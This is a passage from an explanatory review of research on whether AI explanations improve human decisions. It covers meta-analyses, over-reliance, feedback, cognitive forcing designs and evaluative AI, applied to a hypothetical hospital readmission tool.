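Explained predictions would raise the nurses' accuracy by about 5 points over no support, but the explanations would account for only about 1 of those points. If scores follow a bell curve, a random participant with explained predictions would outscore a random participant with no support 64% of the time, and one with unexplained predictions 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

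Haag also graded how well each study guarded against bias, for example by assigning participants to groups at random and reporting every planned result. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The overall figure of 0.09 is therefore probably a little too high.

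The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Of the three types, only feature attributions had a significant benefit of their own, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the differences.

All these figures are averages over very different tasks and displays, so a hospital can't infer its own result from them. Some of the systems without explanations also showed how confident they were, which may have narrowed the gap. Haag counted only accuracy, not whether explanations saved time or taught people something. But the small average does not seem to come from large benefits and large harms cancelling out. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, the average stayed at 0.10 and the rest agreed fairly well. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) drew on only nine articles and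 found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions alone.

### Do people and systems do better together?

People can make much better decisions with a system's help and still be less accurate than the system alone. If nurses are right 70% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a system that is right 80% of the time, the system has helped them, but the hospital would have made more correct decisions by following the system every time. Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

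*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by a standardised difference of 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

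Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered far more. When the people did, the combination outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
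|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. People who could barely tell real reviews from fake ones had little basis for overruling the AI, and they overruled it when it was right.

The pattern has continued with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies of generative AI, extract their results and update the analysis as new papers appear. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

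Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the system gave explanations. The explanations may not have caused the larger gains, because systems with explanations may also have differed from the others in accuracy or in the tasks people used them for. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for controlled experiments to test.

### Does feedback make explanations useful?

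Most participants in these experiments never found out whether they had decided correctly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that the experiments therefore underestimate how well people and AI could perform together. A user who is told the correct answer after each case can learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong, and perhaps what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

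Berger and colleagues checked the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants feedback. Participants typically completed about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was a gain of 0.30, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in the studies without explanations.

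None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, so the comparison is between different experiments. Researchers who give feedback may also choose easier tasks, pay participants for accuracy or use a system whose skill is closer to the participants' own, and any of these could produce the gain.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, varied both explanations and outcome feedback. In two experiments with a total of 1,511 people, participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the estimate of a model that was right about 79% of the time and could revise their own. Some saw no explanation, some saw a SHAP chart of the facts that most influenced the model's estimates overall, and some saw a LIME chart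 of the facts that influenced its estimate for that couple. Half of each group learned the actual outcome after each couple. Participants could earn up to $5 extra for accurate estimates.

Neither chart made the final estimates more accurate in either experiment. Feedback reduced errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but the reduction in the second was about a third of that and not significant. Explanations were no more useful with feedback than without it, which is not what one would expect from Berger and colleagues' account.

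Feedback changed how people used the advice. They moved closer to the model's estimates on average, but the share of revisions that went past the model's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. People who had followed the model and seen it do worse than their own first guess often went against it on later couples.

Ahn and colleagues' study may be a poor test of what people can learn from feedback. Participants saw only ten outcomes that counted, plus two for practice, and single outcomes are noisy evidence of a forecaster's skill. A few hundred cases might teach users much more, but the results don't suggest that adding brief feedback is enough to make explanations effective.

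### When the system and its users are equally good

Several studies before 2021 reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight of these studies and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time without help and 75% of the time with help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded those participants to agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them recognise the AI's errors.

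Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. About 100 people completed each version. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most. For the logic questions, no program could write adequate explanations, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

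Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned five cents for every correct answer, and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so they could not get the bonus by copying it.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but no type of explanation added a significant improvement. Highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand did no better than the computed ones.

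On beer reviews and logic questions, the overall scores combined two opposite effects: explanations of the AI's answers made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's mistakes and became more sceptical.

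These results also complicate the case for feedback, because everyone in the experiment received it and explanations still did not improve on a simple confidence score. The experiment also used an AI chosen to match its users, which shows why studies with feedback might report more synergy for reasons other than the feedback.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The book reviews suggest that explanations may help people who can recognise an error. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

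Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table adds the reported changes to that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Ordinary model | Biased model |
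|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used the biased model without heat maps and by 9.1 points when they used it with them. The difference is not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

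The heat maps faithfully exposed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the model using bone density to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to ignore it, but most apparently either did not recognise the fault or did not let it change their diagnosis.

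### The car price experiment

Users may also treat an explanation as a reason to trust the system in general, without checking what it contains. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in an online experiment (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). They asked 200 people to decide whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, a SHAP chart showed how features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and nobody received feedback.

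The main measure was how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened with an average of one of the twelve cars. People corrected their own mistakes by following the AI with an average of only 0.6 cars.

After the task, participants rated the AI's transparency, its competence and its responsibility for the outcome. People who had seen charts found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible, and people with these views had given up more correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase harmful reliance by raising trust and shifting responsibility to the AI. However, their statistical model also shows that among people with the same level of trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer correct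 answers.

The evidence for harm is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers assigned the charts at random, so the fairest test is to compare the two groups directly. The correlation they report implies that people with charts gave up about 0.3 more correct answers over the twelve cars, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 200 participants. The researchers did not assign trust or responsibility at random, so people who had just followed the AI many times may have rated it as competent because they had followed it.

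Across all participants, those who found the AI more transparent tended to follow more of its right advice and, to almost the same degree, more of its wrong advice. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' results for beer reviews and logic questions, where explanations made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them tell which advice to accept.

### Trials with professionals

Explanations have helped professionals in at least one recent trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

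| Advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

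Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Each group had only 23 to 30 members, so differences in skill between the groups may have contributed.

The advice also differed in quality. GPT-4 answers more accurately when it writes out its reasoning, and the gap between 75% and 80% is one patient in 20. Correct advice about that patient could account for several of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. They found no significant effect when they kept only the patients for whom all three forms were right or all three were wrong, though they note that this leaves out the patients for whom advice could matter most.

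The researchers attribute the gain to the radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and reject faulty advice. The last column of the table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, but they followed right diagnoses somewhat more often (91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%). GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the trial found no synergy.

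Other professionals have gained little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The three fraud analysts in the previous section did no better with explanations than with a risk score alone.

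A positive result is weak evidence that explanations improve decisions if the trial included no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct recommendations. In that setting, anything that makes people more willing to agree will improve their accuracy, and over-reliance cannot occur.

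### Why do explanations add so little?

For a decision between two options, the effect of explanations on accuracy has a simple form. Let *a* be the share of the system's recommendations that are right. If explanations raise the acceptance of right advice by *r* percentage points and of wrong advice by *w*, accuracy changes by

*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*.

If a system is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes users 5 points more likely to accept both right and wrong advice improves accuracy by 4 − 1 = 3 points, even though users are no better at spotting errors. With the car price AI, which was right half the time, the same change would have no effect. Users often accept most right advice already, so their acceptance of wrong advice has more room to rise. If a system is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 1 point and of wrong advice by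 5, the gain and the loss almost cancel. Explanations can therefore change people's behaviour considerably even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why *w* rises, or why it does not fall. Matschak and colleagues think that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This fits the beer reviews, the logic questions, and the trivia experiment described earlier, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, right or wrong. It fits less well with Ahn and colleagues' charts, which barely increased people's reliance on the model, and Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps, which did not make clinicians follow the biased model more. A bar chart or a heat map may be less persuasive than an argument in words.

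Another possibility is that checking an explanation takes more effort than it saves. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform worse when they have to translate information into a form that suits their task. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but a clinician still has to work out what that implies about whether the patient has pneumonia. Haag cites an experiment with medical images in which explanations of why the model gave its answer required less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations of how the model worked or what would change its answer.

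The length of an explanation does not seem to determine whether it helps. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses and its step-by-step reasoning were both roughly 200 words long, yet radiologists did much better with the reasoning. The fraud analysts spent longer on each purchase when they had explanations, so users do not simply ignore them to save time. The effort account explains the book review results well, because the errors there were easy to see. But none of the experiments described here varied only how easy checking was, so the evidence for this account is indirect.

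Berger and colleagues' claim that users cannot learn from explanations without feedback has been tested most directly, and the results count against it. Ahn and colleagues found no benefit from combining explanations with feedback, and participants in Bansal and colleagues' study had feedback throughout. Feedback may still be necessary but not sufficient. A user who does not understand a chart will learn little from being told that the prediction was wrong, and even one who does may need more than a dozen cases.

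A discharge nurse sees many more cases than that, but the feedback is slower and harder to interpret. A patient may be readmitted up to 30 days after discharge, by which time the nurse may have forgotten what the screen showed. If a patient with a 70% risk gets a home visit and stays out of hospital, the nurse can't tell whether the prediction was too high or the visit worked.

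## How can grounds be presented so that users catch errors?

Explanations add little to users' accuracy on average, but people catch far more of a system's mistakes with some displays than with others. Designers have tried making answers quicker to check, getting users to think before they see the advice, showing evidence instead of a recommendation, and showing where the system is likely to be wrong.

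### Making an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If a program only reports that the maze has a way out, the user has to solve the maze to check. If the program also draws its route, the user only has to check whether the route crosses a wall.

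They contrast this with a program that judges whether a film review is positive. It wrongly answers "positive" and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, so the user has to read the whole review to discover the mistake. But highlighting works well for some questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer.

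What users need to see also depends on the exact question. A route to one exit is enough for a user to check that a person can reach that exit. To check that it is the nearest of three exits, the user would need to see the shortest route to each.

Even an inaccurate system can help users who can recognise its correct answers. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Avery can always tell when the AI is right, so she accepts those answers and classifies the other images herself. Their expected accuracy together is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, which is higher than either could achieve alone.

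Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its predictions. In all five tasks where this was possible, people using the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just a prediction and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so the pattern illustrates their theory but is not a strong test of it.

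Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw its route as a coloured line. The line made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

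Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the line showing the AI's route through a maze with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace the steps themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, because people check when the benefit seems worth the effort.

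The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, its route went visibly through a wall. Most explanations don't contain such clear proof of a mistake. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with an AI's help. Highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect on over-reliance. When participants saw only the AI's label and that label was wrong, the tutors followed it 66% of the time and the members of the public 75.5%.

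No explanation can prove in advance that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, but a nurse can verify the facts behind the prediction. Suppose the prediction is based on a kidney diagnosis and a recent hospital stay. If the screen links the diagnosis to the test results and the stay to its discharge letter, the nurse can check both in seconds. Without the links, the nurse might have to search the whole record.

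### Asking users to think before they see the advice

People, including professionals, tend to anchor on a recommendation they see before forming their own opinion. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested scores. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

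Designers can use *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt a quick decision and make the user think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others saw it only after making a first decision, which they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

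| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three forcing designs worked about equally well, reducing over-reliance from 64% to 48%. People using them still caught far fewer errors than people working without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people benefited less from good advice. Since a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, the averages in the table imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

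Participants found the forcing designs more complex but not more mentally demanding, and on average they did not like these designs significantly less. Across all the designs, however, people caught the most errors with the ones they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, who were also the ones who preferred to get the advice at once. A hospital that chose a screen by asking nurses which one they liked could therefore pick the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

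Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. According to Romeo and Conti, Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who diagnosed first sometimes held on to their diagnosis too firmly and sometimes trusted the AI too much later. Showing the AI's diagnosis first improved overall accuracy but misled doctors more when the AI was wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how people responded in 206 trials where their first answer differed from the AI's. Those who were least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure. This pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for which answer was correct. Asking nurses to decide first will therefore help only if they tend to be right when they feel sure. The percentages are rough because the data came from just 27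 people.

The type of question users are asked can also affect how much they over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people worked on writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

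The discharge nurse might question an assumption ("Does this patient really have kidney disease?") or ask a what-if question ("What would the risk be without it?"). The tool can compute the answer to the second question, but only someone with access to the patient or the chart can answer the first.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical design removes the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses a hypothesis and asks the system for the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to name the best. A doctor could ask for the evidence for and against pneumonia, then for and against heart failure.

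*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an early version, which uses a measure called the weight of evidence. For a fact *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ].

The weight is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose the readmission tool scores a patient who has kidney disease but no recent stay, and that the four types of patient are equally common. Kidney disease occurs in 77% of patients who return and 37% of those who don't, so its weight is +0.73 (using natural logarithms). The figures for having no recent stay are 31% and 59%, so its weight is −0.66. The nurse would see two facts of similar strength, one for readmission and one against, whereas the present screen shows only "30%" and no flag.

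In two experiments, people who used the evidence display decided more accurately and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw recommendations with explanations. However, those who used the evidence display made mistakes slightly more often when the model was right. They also paid more attention to the displayed evidence than to their own background knowledge. This could be a drawback on a ward, where a nurse who concentrates on the two weights may forget that the patient's daughter will be staying for the month.

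Later tests have been less encouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think much as people do when they use ordinary recommendations. Displaying evidence doesn't ensure that people read it, and weighing several facts takes more effort than accepting one answer.

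*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested five designs on 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a text contained a given theme. One group had no AI. The other four groups had a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation. As the title indicates, similar performance can hide a bias in how people decide.

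The researchers measured this with two quantities from signal detection theory. If H is the share of real cases that people detect, F is the share of false alarms, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F), and criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)].

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of case, and the criterion, *c*, measures how readily they say "yes". Suppose half of all patients will be readmitted. Nurses who detect 80% of them and wrongly flag 20% of the others are right 80% of the time. Nurses who detect 90% and wrongly flag 30% are also right 80% of the time, but their *c* is −0.38 instead of 0 because they say "yes" more readily. They would flag more patients for home visits, which matters if a hospital can offer only a few, but a study that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

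Some operators already work with tools of this kind. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) describes GridOptions, a tool in the control rooms of the electricity grid company TenneT that offers operators options for relieving congestion. Evaluative AI may suit such work better than discharge planning, because an operator can compare several possible actions, while the nurse mostly has to decide whether one patient gets a visit.

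### Showing where the system may be wrong

The simplest warning is a confidence display, which can direct attention to doubtful cases if the system's confidence is well calibrated. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people often struggle to use percentages, and the labels "low", "medium" and "high" may work better. But labels hide information. If "high" covers every risk above 50%, a nurse can't tell a patient at 55% from one at 95%.

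Without such a display, users may become more confident whether or not the system is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the AI's help, but their confidence did not match the AI's accuracy. The developers plan to add indicators of certainty to the screen. These may not be enough, since confidence displays did not produce synergy in the 2024 analysis that Berger and colleagues re-examined.

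Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The developer takes past cases that the model did not learn from and looks up the probability it gave to the right answer in each. The developer then sets a cut-off that at least 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. The guarantee holds on average for any model, as long as new cases come from the same population as the past ones.

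If the four types of patient were equally common, the readmission tool's cut-off would be 30%. The formula gives the actual outcome a probability of at least 30% for 92.5% of patients. Patients with a risk of 10% or 20% get the answer "will not return". Patients with a risk of 30% or 70% get both "will return" and "will not return", because each has a probability of at least 30%. For the patient at 70%, this answer is correct but less informative to the nurse than the number.

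Sets are more useful when there are many options, as when a system narrows ten possible diagnoses to two. Even then, the error rate for some groups can be higher than the guaranteed rate. In the example, one in five of the patients with a 20% risk of returning will return despite the answer "will not return", which is twice the guaranteed error rate of one in ten.

Mistaken or missing entries need a different warning. For a blank field, the tool could show "no score: hospital stays missing". It could also compare entries and warn the nurse when a patient has a kidney diagnosis but normal kidney tests. In the apartment price experiments, a warning about an unusual layout removed the disadvantage of showing people the model's weights, which suggests that such warnings can direct attention where it is needed.

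Users can also learn a system's weaknesses in advance, so that they can focus on the cases where it is more likely to be wrong. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that this helped people controlling a changing process with an AI's support. Developers can look for weaknesses by training a small decision tree on the model's past mistakes. The screen for the Taiwanese readmission model, for example, could show nurses a warning about the model's scores for patients going to a care facility.

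In 2022, MIT News described an earlier approach, which teaches users before they start work. A radiologist would review selected cases that show where the model tends to be right or wrong. The order of the cases may matter. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. They also review a study by Kupfer and colleagues in which people selecting job applicants checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes. Stressing the participants' responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

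### A redesigned screen for the readmission tool

The table gives a possible replacement for the nurse's present screen, in the order in which the nurse would see it.

| What appears on the screen | Grounds it shows |
|---|---|
| Kidney disease: yes, with a link to the latest kidney test. Hospital stay: 2–5 June, with a link to the discharge letter. | Case evidence |
| A warning if an entry is missing or contradicts another | Case evidence |
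| "Are both entries correct? Do you know anything else that matters, such as help at home?" | None: a prompt to check and think |
| Risk: 70%. Without kidney disease: 20%. Without the recent stay: 30%. | Model's workings |
| "Of 200 patients with this score here last year, 140 returned, 30 of them for planned treatment." | Track record |
| "Not tested for patients going to a care facility" | Track record |

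Most of this information is also on the FDA's list. The experiments support including the links, which make checking easy, and showing the nurse the evidence before the score. The flag could come last, next to the 50% threshold, so that the nurse can distinguish the forecast from the hospital's policy.

The link to the kidney test would expose a mistaken code, and the question about help at home would remind the nurse of the daughter's stay. But the screen would not reveal an error in the formula. The hospital's analysts would have to find that from the results of many patients.

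A model like Comet would need a different first row, because nobody can check thousands of entries. The screen could show the few entries whose removal would change the score most, with related entries grouped together. The nurse would depend on the software to pick the right ones, so before using it the hospital would have to test whether the selected entries are the ones the model relied on.

No experiment has tested this combination. The hospital could compare it with the old screen using past patients' records, with mistakes added to some of them. It should count how many mistakes the nurses find, how often they reject good predictions and how long they take.

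### What do these designs cost?

Whether checking is worth the time depends on how common errors are. Suppose a patient whose true risk is 20% gets a home visit because of a mistaken kidney code, while another patient at 70% gets none. With the costs and benefits assumed earlier for home visits, moving the visit to the second patient saves an expected 0.5 × 0.1 × $16,300 = $815. If 2% of flagged patients have such a code, a check that always finds it is worth about $16 per flagged patient. That could pay for a minute spent checking two links but not for an hour spent reading the full record.

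Time pressure also undermines these designs. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people with less time to make their final decision anchored more strongly on the AI's advice, although they resisted anchoring better in tasks that required logical reasoning. A hurried nurse may confirm that both entries are correct without opening either link.

In the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations increased mental load, and offering several types of explanation did not help people detect wrong advice. But very simple explanations could mislead people, so shortening the text is not enough. In line with the FDA's advice, the readmission screen could show the first four rows by default and the rest on request.

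Users are likely to tire of warnings with repeated use, an effect that short experiments can't measure. If a warning appears for 20 patients in every 100 and only two of them have a wrong entry, nine out of ten warnings lead to a pointless check, and nurses may start to dismiss them all. A stricter rule would produce fewer false warnings but miss more errors. The hospital could also limit the warnings to patients whose flag would disappear if one entry were wrong.

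The most serious drawback of forcing designs may be under-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, they raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these effects nearly cancelled out. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 19 = 2.6 points. In-Mind argues that people already underestimate highly accurate systems and often make their results worse by intervening. Designs that make users more sceptical of every recommendation therefore become harder to justify as systems improve, unless following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

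Warnings about specific entries and links to the evidence are less likely to have this effect, because they give the nurse a reason to doubt one score but not the others. The hospital can check this by recording when nurses override the tool and why. If they usually cite a wrong entry or a fact missing from the record, the screen is probably working as intended. If they usually give no reason, they may have stopped trusting the tool.
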